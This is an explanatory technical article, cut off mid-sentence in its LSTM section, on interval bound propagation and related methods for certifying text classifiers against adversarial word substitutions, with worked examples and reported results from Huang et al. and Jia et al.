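# Interval Bound Propagation for Certifying Text Classifiers Against Word Substitutions, and Why Linear Relaxations Give Tighter Bounds

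## Word substitutions, certificates and interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer on every input in a given set. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input number and computes such limits for every number inside the network, layer by layer, up to the output. For a text classifier, such as a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, IBP can prove that replacing any combination of words with listed near-synonyms won't change the answer. Researchers developed the method on images in 2018, and two groups applied it to text in 2019. IBP needs little computation, but its limits are often much wider than the range of values the network really takes. Linear relaxation, a family of methods that needs more computation, is meant to give tighter limits.

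### From words to class scores

A text classifier first looks up each word in a table that assigns it an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. A sentence of L words becomes L vectors, which the network passes through a series of layers. Most layers consist of an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant, followed by a nonlinear activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. With only two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the prediction.

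The simplest film-review model in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) averages the word vectors of a review and feeds the average through a two-layer network to produce a single logit. Replacing one word in a review of L words moves the average by the difference between the new and old vectors, divided by L. This change is small in a long review, but thirty replacements chosen to push the average in the same direction can add up to a large change.

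### The attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that does this automatically. The attacker can only submit texts to the classifier and read off the class probabilities. At each step, the attack picks a random word and collects up to eight neighbours from an embedding space adjusted to place synonyms close together. A language model ranks these candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and from the best four the attack keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class. A genetic algorithm repeats this step across a population of 60 altered texts, combining words from the more successful ones to form new texts, for up to 20 generations.

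The attack was tested on a sentiment classifier with 90% accuracy on film reviews. It succeeded on 97% of the correctly classified reviews tried, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded on 70% of examples in a second task, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in that task are about nine words long, which leaves fewer words to change. One negative review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot". The classifier called it positive after "terrible" was replaced with "horrific" and a few similar swaps were made, such as "youngsters" for "kids".

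*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had taken a different approach, for an attacker with full access to the model. It used the gradient, which is also used in training, to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the classifier's loss (its measure of error). The estimate for replacing symbol a with symbol b is the derivative of the loss with respect to b minus the derivative with respect to a, so one backward pass through the network is enough to rank every possible swap. HotFlip began as an attack on single characters. When it was adapted to words and limited to replacements with close embeddings and the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 2% of the correctly classified test sentences, so the danger of word substitution lies mostly in changing many words at once.

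Both attacks are now old, but similar work continues. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents another genetic attack with a new way of proposing replacements.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

The obvious defence is to add altered texts to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues retrained their model with 1,000 of their own adversarial reviews. It then classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set, because a text has too many possible versions for the added examples to cover. The substitution set of a position is the set of words that may stand there, including the original. If every word may change, the number of versions of a text is the product of the sizes of its substitution sets. A review in which 40 words have six permitted forms each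 has 6⁴⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³¹, which is near the median number that Jia and colleagues report for real film reviews. Classifying them all at a million per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years. A budget δ, which caps how many words may change at once, reduces the number of versions, but the number still grows steeply with δ.

A search that fails to find an error therefore proves very little. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from image classification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran a standard gradient attack on a seemingly robust network, using an image of a handwritten eight and running 200 steps from ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image that the attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an equally small change that made the network classify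 the image as a two.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed substitution changes a correct prediction. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, treat certification as one of three broad families of defence, alongside training on adversarial examples and methods that detect or control the alterations.

### Four accuracies

Papers in this field report up to four accuracies for the same model, and the names vary. The right-hand column below gives the names used in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), the other founding study on text.

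| Term | A test example counts if | Name in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | the prediction is correct and there is a certificate for it | IBP-verified accuracy |
| Robust accuracy | the prediction is correct under every allowed substitution | oracle accuracy |
| Attack accuracy | the prediction is correct and a particular search finds no substitution that breaks it | adversarial accuracy |
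| Clean accuracy | the prediction on the unaltered text is correct | nominal accuracy |

For one model and one choice of substitution sets, the order is always

certified ≤ robust ≤ attack ≤ clean.

A certificate proves that an example is robust. No search, including the one used in the evaluation, can find substitutions that make the classifier get a robust example wrong. An example that the classifier gets wrong without any substitutions already counts as an error under attack, which gives the last inequality.

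The quantity of interest is robust accuracy, which nobody can compute on long texts. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on it, and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. When the two are far apart, either the attack is weak or the bounds behind the certificates are loose, and there is no way to tell which from these two figures alone. Huang and colleagues could compute robust accuracy on short sentences, where enumeration is feasible. When up to three characters could change, one of their models, trained against HotFlip, had an attack accuracy of 74.9% but a robust accuracy of 25.8%.

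### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the substitution sets used to compute it. It doesn't guarantee that the substitutions preserve meaning, though they mostly do. In Alzantot and colleagues' study with 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the responses to altered reviews matched the original sentiment. Some of the remaining 7.7% may reflect disagreement that readers would also have about unaltered reviews. But among the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, a "beautiful" movie becomes a "handsome" one, and the "worst" writing of the year becomes the "toughest". Someone who reads that a film has tough writing might not take it as a complaint. A certificate over such a set proves that the classifier's prediction stays the same despite a difference that a human reader would notice, which may not be desirable. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme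 example, noting that a classifier should change its prediction when "good" is swapped for "bad".

In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls choosing which property to verify one of the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. The difficulty is clear in text, where no formula defines "means the same", so researchers use a list of neighbouring words instead.

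A certificate for word substitutions does not cover insertions, deletions or paraphrases. The bounds also assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so a certificate that holds by a margin of a millionth deserves some suspicion. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, list soundness under floating-point arithmetic as a separate advantage of their verifier, DeepZ, which suggests that one cannot assume it of other verifiers.

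Finally, a missing certificate is no evidence of an error. The proof method may simply be too weak for that example.

### The interval rules

IBP needs only two rules to get through the kind of network described above. Suppose that a neuron computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and that each input xⱼ lies somewhere between a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The set of all such inputs is a box: each coordinate has its own interval and moves independently of the others. Write the centre of each interval as μⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and its radius as rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. Every allowed input is then xⱼ = μⱼ + tⱼ, with tⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ, and

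z = (Σ wⱼμⱼ + b) + Σ wⱼtⱼ.

The first part is fixed. The second is largest when each tⱼ sits at the end of its range that has the sign of wⱼ, and its value there is Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. It is smallest at the opposite ends, where the value is −Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. So z lies in the interval with

centre Σ wⱼμⱼ + b and radius Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ.

An example is z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 2]. Both input intervals have centre 0.5, and their radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The centre of z is 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and its radius is 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 1.5 = 2.5, so its interval is [−1, 4]. z reaches both ends of this interval, with −1 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, and 4 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Because x₂ has a negative weight, the lower limit of z uses the upper limit of x₂. Using the lower limits of both inputs would wrongly give a lower limit of 2 · 0 − (−1) + 1 = 2.

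The second rule covers activation functions. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input increases, so the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest output. Such a function σ maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. For example, ReLU maps [−1, 4] to [0, 4].

Bounds are sound if they contain every value the network can take. An IBP proof relies only on the fact that both rules are sound and remain sound when applied in sequence. If a layer's true inputs lie within their intervals, its true outputs lie within theirs, and these outputs are the next layer's inputs.

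Tightness is not preserved in the same way. The affine rule gives the exact range for one neuron with independent inputs, but deeper in the network a neuron's inputs all depend on the same words, and intervals do not capture this dependence. Albarghouthi's smallest example adds x to −x. The sum is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the rules add [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and return [−1, 1], which is sound but too wide to be useful. Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependences by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input.

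### From logit bounds to a certificate

At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each logit. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, this certifies that no input in the starting box can change the prediction. With a single logit, the prediction is certified if the whole interval lies on the correct side of zero.

This comparison can fail to certify a prediction that no allowed substitution can change. Suppose the neuron from the example, now with output h in [0, 4], feeds two logits: h + 1 for "positive", the correct class, and 0.5h + 0.5 for "negative". Their intervals, [1, 5] and [0.5, 2.5], overlap, so there is no certificate. But the "positive" logit reaches its minimum at h = 0 and the "negative" logit reaches its maximum at h = 4, and no single text can produce both. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the difference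 of the logits in one step. Here the difference is 0.5h + 0.5, which lies in [0.5, 2.5] and is always positive, so the prediction is certified. This works because the last layer is affine, so the difference of two logits is also an affine function of h, and the first rule applies to it directly.

Once the starting box is set, the calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, however many word combinations the box contains.

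### Where the method came from

Interval arithmetic is older than computer science, and scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors accumulate. Albarghouthi dates its first uses in neural network verification to 2018. That year, *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used abstract interpretation, a general theory for analysing programs on whole sets of inputs, to train networks that come with certificates. Gowal and colleagues used intervals alone on image classifiers and showed that a network can adapt during training until these crude bounds become tight. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) treats the "Box domain" from abstract interpretation and Gowal and colleagues' interval bound propagation as the same method.

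Images suit interval bound propagation because, if each pixel may change by at most ε, the allowed images already form a box with radius ε around every pixel value. A word's substitution set is a handful of separate points in a space of several hundred dimensions, so we have to choose how to enclose them before propagating any bounds. The simplest box runs from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate across the set. It contains all the substitutes, but also a great many points that correspond to no word.

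## Huang et al.: a limited number of substitutions

Jia and colleagues use the smallest box around each word's substitutes. This is looser than necessary when only a few words may change, because it also includes the text in which every word has changed at once. Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, presented an alternative at the EMNLP conference in November 2019. To certify predictions against up to δ word substitutions (or δ character substitutions, for a model that reads text letter by letter), they replaced the input box with a different shape.

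### The simplex and its dilation

Concatenating the embeddings of a sentence's words gives a single vector x₀. Replacing one word changes only that word's part of the vector. Let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all the sentences that differ from the original by exactly one permitted substitution. For δ = 1, these vectors and x₀ are the only allowed inputs. Huang and colleagues enclose them in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. They call this hull a simplex, the general term for triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

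M stays small even when the number of allowed sentences does not. If a sentence has 20 words with five alternatives each, M is 100, but there are 147,351 sentences with up to three changes. Computing the convex hull of all of those is hopeless for long texts, so Huang and colleagues stretch the small hull instead. They keep x₀ where it is and move every other corner away from it by a factor of δ:

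vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

The stretched (or dilated) simplex still has only M + 1 corners, and it contains every sentence with up to δ changes. To see why, take a sentence x with k changes at different positions, where k is at most δ. Each change affects its own stretch of the vector, so the changes simply add up:

x = x₀ + (p_a − x₀) + (p_b − x₀) + … (k terms).

Each difference p − x₀ equals (v − x₀)/δ, which gives

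x = (1 − k/δ)x₀ + (1/δ)(v_a + v_b + …).

The weights on the right are never negative and sum to 1, so x is a weighted average of corners and therefore lies in the hull.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, illustrate this with the string "ab", where a typist may hit z instead of a, or g instead of b. With δ = 2, the string "zg" is halfway between the two stretched corners. They also prove that the construction works for any edit that preserves the length of the text, such as swapping two adjacent letters.

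The drawback of stretching is that the corners no longer correspond to sentences once δ exceeds 1. At δ = 3, each corner is the original sentence with one word moved three times the distance to its substitute, to a point that may not correspond to any word.

### Corners through the first layer

Huang et al. switch to IBP's intervals only after the first layer. An affine function on a convex hull reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, and a ReLU preserves the order of its inputs. So the exact range of a first-layer neuron over the simplex runs from its smallest to its largest value across the M + 1 corners, and finding it doesn't require computing the faces of the polytope. From the second layer on, the ordinary interval rules apply.

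The budget is also easy to change at the first layer. Before the activation function, a neuron's value at vₘ is its value at x₀ plus δ times the difference that the single substitution makes, so one pass through the layer for each single-change sentence is enough for every δ.

### A two-word example

Suppose a sentence has two words whose embeddings are single numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0 in the original sentence, and each word has one substitute with embedding 1. The possible texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus (1, 1) if both words may change. The box is the unit square for both δ = 1 and δ = 2. The simplex is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for δ = 1, and (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) for δ = 2.

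| First-layer neuron | δ | True range | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁ alone | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x₁ alone | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

For δ = 1, the simplex gives the exact range of the sum, which is half as wide as the range from the box. But for δ = 2, the triangle contains the point (2, 0), so the upper bound on a neuron equal to x₁ is 2, although x₁ never exceeds 1.

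This is a serious problem for the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its first linear layer processes each position separately, and information from different words only mixes later, so every first-layer neuron is like the one that reads only x₁. At δ = 2, both words get the interval [0, 2], and a later layer that adds them gets [0, 4], whereas the box gives [0, 2]. At δ = 1, both words get [0, 1], the same as the box, so limiting the number of substitutions does not tighten the bounds.

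The same holds for longer sentences. A neuron that depends on only one word has the same true range whether one word may change or all of them. Evaluating the layer on the unstretched single-change sentences gives exactly this range. The stretched corners give a range δ times as wide, so for such a layer it is better to ignore the budget and let every word change. Linear bounds don't have this difficulty. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) uses dynamic programming to apply a budget to them exactly.

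### What the simplex gains in a convolution

Huang and colleagues' networks begin with a convolution, in which each neuron reads a window of neighbouring words (five in the word-level model). This case lies between the two in the table. Suppose that changing any one word in the window can raise the neuron by at most 2. With δ = 3, the true maximum rise is 6. The simplex also gives 6, while letting all five words change gives 10. Now suppose that one word can raise the neuron by 5 and the other four by 1 each. The true maximum is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but the simplex gives 3 × 5 = 15, which is looser than the 9 from letting all five words change. If the budget is larger than the window, the simplex always gives the looser bound, because it counts more changes than the window has words.

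Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, compared the same three calculations on image classifiers where an attacker may change up to t pixels. They prove that the exact convex hull of all such images is the intersection of the box with a stretched polytope like the one above. In the two-word example at δ = 2, intersecting the triangle with the unit square removes the point (2, 0) and leaves the square, which is the correct region. Bounding an affine function over this intersection also takes little computation, since one adds the t largest contributions instead of multiplying the largest by t. Huang and colleagues had considered the exact hull infeasible to work with. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that their result also applies to word replacement if each word has its own fixed embedding, though each word's substitutes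 must first be enclosed in a box.

In their experiments, the stretched polytope on its own certified fewer images than the plain box once t exceeded 4. They used linear relaxation for the later layers, so the threshold of 4 may not hold for IBP on text, but the arithmetic at the input is the same. A stretched simplex is most useful when the budget is small and each neuron takes input from many words that affect it about equally.

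The bound loosens further after the first layer because the intervals no longer reflect the substitution budget. In the word-level model, a single substitution affects at most five windows. But each window's interval allows for the worst substitution within that window, and the next layer averages over all the windows. So even at δ = 1, the final bound covers the worst substitution in every window at once.

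Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe the method differently, with the intervals taken only after this averaging (pooling) layer. For δ = 1 that is sound and avoids the loss, since every allowed sentence goes through the convolution and the pooling as a whole. But stretching these intervals to cover larger budgets is not sound, because the ReLU comes before the pooling. Suppose a neuron has the value −1 and each of two substitutions raises it by 1. After the ReLU, neither substitution alone changes the output, so stretching still allows for no change, but both together raise the output to 1. Huang and colleagues' formulas take the intervals directly after the first layer, where stretching is sound.

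### Training for certificates

Huang and colleagues also used the bounds in training. For a given sentence they form an artificial set of logits, in which the correct class has its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. The loss on these logits is at least as high as the loss on any allowed sentence. With z for the ordinary logits, ẑ(δ) for the artificial ones, y for the correct class and ℓ for the usual cross-entropy loss, the training objective is

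(1 − λ) · ℓ(z, y) + λ · ℓ(ẑ(δ), y).

The worst-case weight λ is the share of the objective given to the bound. Huang and colleagues write the formula with κ = 1 − λ, the weight of the ordinary loss. They lower κ linearly from 1 to 0.25 during training, so λ rises from 0 to 0.75 and the network learns to classify before it has to keep its intervals narrow. They train with a budget of δ = 3 and test with budgets from 1 to 6.

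Huang and colleagues trained three models: one on the words of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), one on its characters and one on the characters of AG News. SST has 67,349 training examples and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG News has 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles on four topics.

All three models are small, with one convolutional layer of 100 filters followed by a ReLU, an average over positions and a final linear layer. The AG News model has two additional layers of 100 units before the final layer, and its filters span ten characters instead of five. The word model uses GloVe embeddings, which are standard pretrained word vectors with 300 numbers each, and keeps them fixed during training. The character models learn their own embeddings of 150 numbers.

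For the word model, Huang and colleagues took substitutes from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, and kept only synonyms with the same part of speech. For the character models, each character may change into one particular neighbour on an American keyboard. The next table gives the largest number of versions of any one test text, including the original.

| Model | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
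| SST words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News characters | 722 | 260,282 | not given |

In the middle row, the sentence with the most versions allows 205 single typos, which can combine into more than 1.4 million sentences with up to three typos. All of these lie inside a simplex with only 206 corners. The word-level task in the top row is mild, since no test sentence has more than 48 single-word alternatives in total.

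### Comparison with exhaustive enumeration

These numbers are small enough for Huang and colleagues to try every version of every test text, up to δ = 3 on SST and δ = 2 on AG News. They compared IBP training with normal training and two other defences, adversarial training and data augmentation. Adversarial training adds the loss on a harmful alteration found by the gradient-based attack HotFlip, and data augmentation adds the loss on a random alteration. Both give equal weight to the original and the altered text. The next table has a column for each of the four kinds of training, and all figures are in per cent.

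| Model and budget | Accuracy | Normal | Data augmentation | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, δ = 3 | clean | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST characters, δ = 3 | under HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST characters, δ = 3 | robust | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST words, δ = 3 | clean | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST words, δ = 3 | under HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
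| SST words, δ = 3 | robust | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2 | clean | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2 | under HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2 | robust | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

On SST with character substitutions, the HotFlip attack alone would have given the wrong ranking. Adversarial training scores slightly higher than IBP training against HotFlip, but far lower under full enumeration, 25.8% to 73.1%. The IBP-trained model has the same accuracy under both tests. HotFlip failed to change one model's correct negative prediction for "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" made the prediction positive.

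IBP training helps much less on SST words. It reaches a robust accuracy of 76.5%, against 74.6% for adversarial training. This 1.9-point gain is about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, and comes with a 3.3-point drop in clean accuracy. Even normal training reaches 69.8%, because with so few synonyms per sentence, a stronger defence has little to protect against. The certificates are therefore a better reason to use IBP training on words than the extra robustness, since they still take little compute at budgets where enumeration is infeasible.

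IBP training lowers clean accuracy relative to normal training by 5.6 points on SST characters, 3.1 on SST words and 1.9 on AG News. The drop can be far larger with more kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues trained a character model on SST against one keyboard typo combined with one swap of adjacent characters, using the stretched hull for both. Clean accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 77.0% under normal training, and robust accuracy was 47.0%. They attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the many extra points in the hull. When they enclosed only the typos and searched through the swaps one by one, clean accuracy was 70.2% and robust accuracy was 48.7%. On AG News, where they allowed edits only near the start of the text, the hull alone did as well as the mixed method.

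### When the single edits are already too many

Huang and colleagues count two forward passes per certificate, but this excludes the M + 1 evaluations of the first layer, which take little compute for a few dozen synonyms but a lot for every possible typo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character to be replaced with any other, as well as insertions and deletions, so a single edit can produce up to 33,742 versions of an SST sentence and 85,686 of an AG News text.

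With that many versions, IBP had no advantage. On one AG News model it took 16.8 seconds per text, against 16.2 seconds for trying every version, and it certified only 27.8% of the texts, although 47.9% were robust. IBP should have an advantage with larger budgets, because the number of versions to try grows rapidly while stretching takes no extra computation. But stretching doesn't work for insertions and deletions, which shift all the later characters to new positions, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues could use IBP only for a single edit.

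Their results also give an independent measure of how loose the bounds are on networks not trained for IBP. Each network has a single convolutional layer and was trained to limit how far any edit can move its output. On SST, with one version of this training, 39.7% of sentences were robust and IBP certified 33.9%. With another version, 48.8% were robust but IBP certified only 16.1%. Huang et al. take the intervals after the pooling layer, so only the final linear layer operates on intervals. That layer treats its inputs as independent, which was enough to leave two thirds of the robust sentences uncertified in the second case.

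### Bringing synonyms closer together

Huang and colleagues also found that IBP gave loose bounds on their own models. IBP can be applied to any of them, but it failed to certify most examples when the model was trained without IBP. They suspected that the bounds were loose because the simplex was large. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which doesn't guarantee that synonyms are close. If a substitute lies far from the original word, the simplex is large and the initial intervals are wide.

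To test this, Huang et al. repeated the word-level experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, which are GloVe vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The share of examples that IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2% (presumably percentage points), with the largest gain under normal training at δ = 1. Certified accuracy also rose for the IBP-trained model, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

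The result supports their explanation, but only part of the gain comes from tighter bounds. Robust accuracy rose too, so the rest comes from models that are harder to fool. The adjustment also used synonym pairs from PPDB, the database that supplied the substitutes, so it brought closer together many of the words that the test swaps. The gain may be smaller with another list of synonyms.

Volume is also a doubtful measure of a region's size, though Huang and colleagues describe size that way. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that two regions with nearly the same volume can give very different bounds. The distance from a word to its substitutes matters more directly, because halving every such distance halves the width of every first-layer interval before the activation function.

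### Depth and architecture

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only shallow networks made of convolutional and fully connected layers. They expect the bounds to become looser as layers are added, so a deeper network might have better clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. They left to future work recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and self-attention, the central operation of a Transformer.

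Stretching can't handle recurrent networks because it requires the first layer to be an affine map. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason their generalised version can't handle such networks either. Transformers have the position-wise layer described above, but they usually also have a tokenizer, a program that groups characters into larger units before the network reads them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that a method for character edits would have to account for the tokenizer too. A single typo can change how a word is divided into units, so the altered text may no longer line up with the original position by position.

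## Jia et al.: every word may change

Huang and colleagues left recurrent networks and attention to future work. At the same conference, Jia and colleagues of Stanford University presented interval rules for both. They set no limit on the number of substitutions, so an attacker may replace every word of a text at once. They also tested on full-length film reviews, which have far too many versions to check one by one.

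### The substitution sets

As in Alzantot and colleagues' attack, the candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, as long as they lie within a certain distance. These embeddings only determine which substitutions are allowed, and the classifier takes GloVe vectors as input. In Jia and colleagues' example, "made" may become "accomplished" or "delivered", "best" has four substitutes and "films" has three. Counting the original words, the phrase "made one of the best films" therefore has 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions. Reviews in the IMDB film-review dataset can be hundreds of words long. The median review has about 10³¹ versions, and the maximum is about 10²⁷¹.

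The original attack replaces one word at a time and looks up neighbours and language-model scores in the altered text, so each replacement can change which others are allowed. A word can also change several times and drift far from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead fix every substitution set in advance, using the original text, and let each word change only once. The options for one word then do not depend on the choices made for the others, so the allowed texts are all combinations of these options.

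A language model removes substitutes that fit poorly. It computes the log-probability of the passage from six words before the substitute to six words after it, and drops the substitute if this value is more than 5 below that of the original passage. With natural logarithms, a drop of 5 makes the passage about 150 times less likely.

This filter applies only at test time; the model is trained against all the neighbours, including those the filter would remove. According to the instructions published with Jia and colleagues' code, their convolutional network (CNN) certifies about 66% of the development set (reviews held back for tuning) without the filter, and 72.5% of 1,000 reviews from that set with it. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the filter. The main results all use the filter, so their certificates don't cover the substitutes it removed, even ones that a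 reader would accept.

### Why not merge the synonyms?

A simpler defence needs no bounds. It gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same embedding, so swapping one for another changes nothing and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. For this to work, a word must share its embedding with all its neighbours, which must share it with all of theirs, and so on.

When Jia and colleagues computed the resulting groups for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each link in the chain joins two words that are close in the embedding space, but the chain connects opposites. Merging this group would make a sentiment classifier useless, because it couldn't tell "good" from "bad". Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours, so merging would have no effect on them.

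With IBP, the words' neighbour sets can overlap without being merged. A certificate for a review containing "good" covers replacing "good" with any of its neighbours, but not with a word that is only a neighbour of one of those neighbours.

Merging words works better for typos. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), presents "robust encodings", which map each cluster of words to a shared code before classification. This raised average accuracy under adversarial typos from 7% to 71% across six text classification datasets.

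### The box around each word

Write φ(w) for the embedding of word w. For position i in the text and coordinate j of the embedding, the box has the limits

lᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

where w runs over the substitution set at position i. Together, the boxes for all positions form one large box, and the interval rules can start from there. Finding the limits takes one look at each substitute, however many combinations there are.

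Each coordinate's interval is as narrow as possible, but the box as a whole is larger than necessary. The word with the largest first coordinate is usually not the word with the largest second coordinate, yet the box contains a point that has both. The convex hull of the substitutes excludes such points, and *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) calls it the theoretical optimum because no smaller convex set contains all the substitutes. The hull of nine words has at most nine corners, all of which are real words, while a box in 300 dimensions can have 2³⁰⁰ corners, almost none of which are words.

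How much the box adds to the hull depends on the direction in which the substitutes are spread. Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two substitutes have the embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 2). The three points lie on a line, but the smallest box around them is a square with sides of length 2, which also contains (0, 2) and (2, 0). If we instead describe each point by the sum and the difference of its coordinates, the points become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). The smallest box is now the line segment from the first point to the last, so it adds nothing to the hull.

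Jia and colleagues let training find such a change of coordinates. They pass each pretrained GloVe vector through a linear layer g and a ReLU before drawing the box:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(GloVe vector of w)).

The weights of g are learned with the rest of the network. Training rewards narrow bounds, so it should push g towards coordinates in which a box fits tightly around the substitutes.

The box must come after g, not before it. In the example, drawing the box first gives the square with both coordinates in [0, 2]. The affine rule then puts their difference in [−2, 2], although the difference is 0 for all three words. If we instead apply g to each word and then take the smallest and largest results, we get exactly 0. This order never gives wider intervals, because it uses the true range over the words. It works only while the network processes each word separately, because once a layer has combined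 several words, there are too many combinations to check. The box can come before or after the ReLU with the same result, since a ReLU preserves the order of its inputs.

To test the layer, Jia and colleagues tried two alternatives. One left out g and used the GloVe vectors directly. The other kept g but drew the box around the GloVe vectors and passed it through g with the affine rule. They could not train a CNN to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set with either alternative, compared with 72.5% for the full method on 1,000 development reviews. The second alternative uses the same network as the full method and differs only in how it calculates the bounds, so a looser box at the input is enough to lower certified accuracy substantially.

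They also measured the boxes, dividing the width in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation across the vocabulary. After IBP training of the CNN, the average width was smaller than with the original GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after normal training. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later extended this with a training loss designed for the embeddings.

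### Products and softmax

The affine and activation rules are enough for feedforward networks and CNNs. Recurrent networks and attention also multiply computed values by each other, and attention uses the softmax function.

Take a product xy with x in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂]. For any fixed y, the product is a straight line in x, so its extremes are at l₁ and u₁. The same holds with x and y swapped. The smallest and largest values must therefore be among the four corner values

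l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂.

With x in [−1, 2] and y in [3, 4], the corner values are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies in [−4, 8]. A dot product of two vectors is a sum of such products, so we can bound each product, then add the lower limits together and the upper limits together.

Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₘ into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight of item c is

exp(z_c) / Σ exp(zⱼ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_c)),

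where the second sum leaves out c itself. The right-hand form shows that the weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its upper bound therefore combines the highest possible score for c with the lowest for all the others:

u = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(lⱼ)), with the sum over all j other than c.

The lower bound on a weight uses the lower limit of its own score and the upper limits of the others. With three items and scores in [0, 1], each weight lies between 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.16 and e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.58. Each bound is exact on its own, but the weights must sum to 1, and three weights at the upper bound would sum to about 1.73. This is one way attention loses precision.

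On a computer, the exponentials can overflow or cancel, so Jia and colleagues calculate the logarithms of the weights instead and rearrange the formula to keep the result accurate.

### LSTMs and attention

The product rule is what makes it possible to handle the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a memory vector through the text. At each word, it updates the memory roughly as

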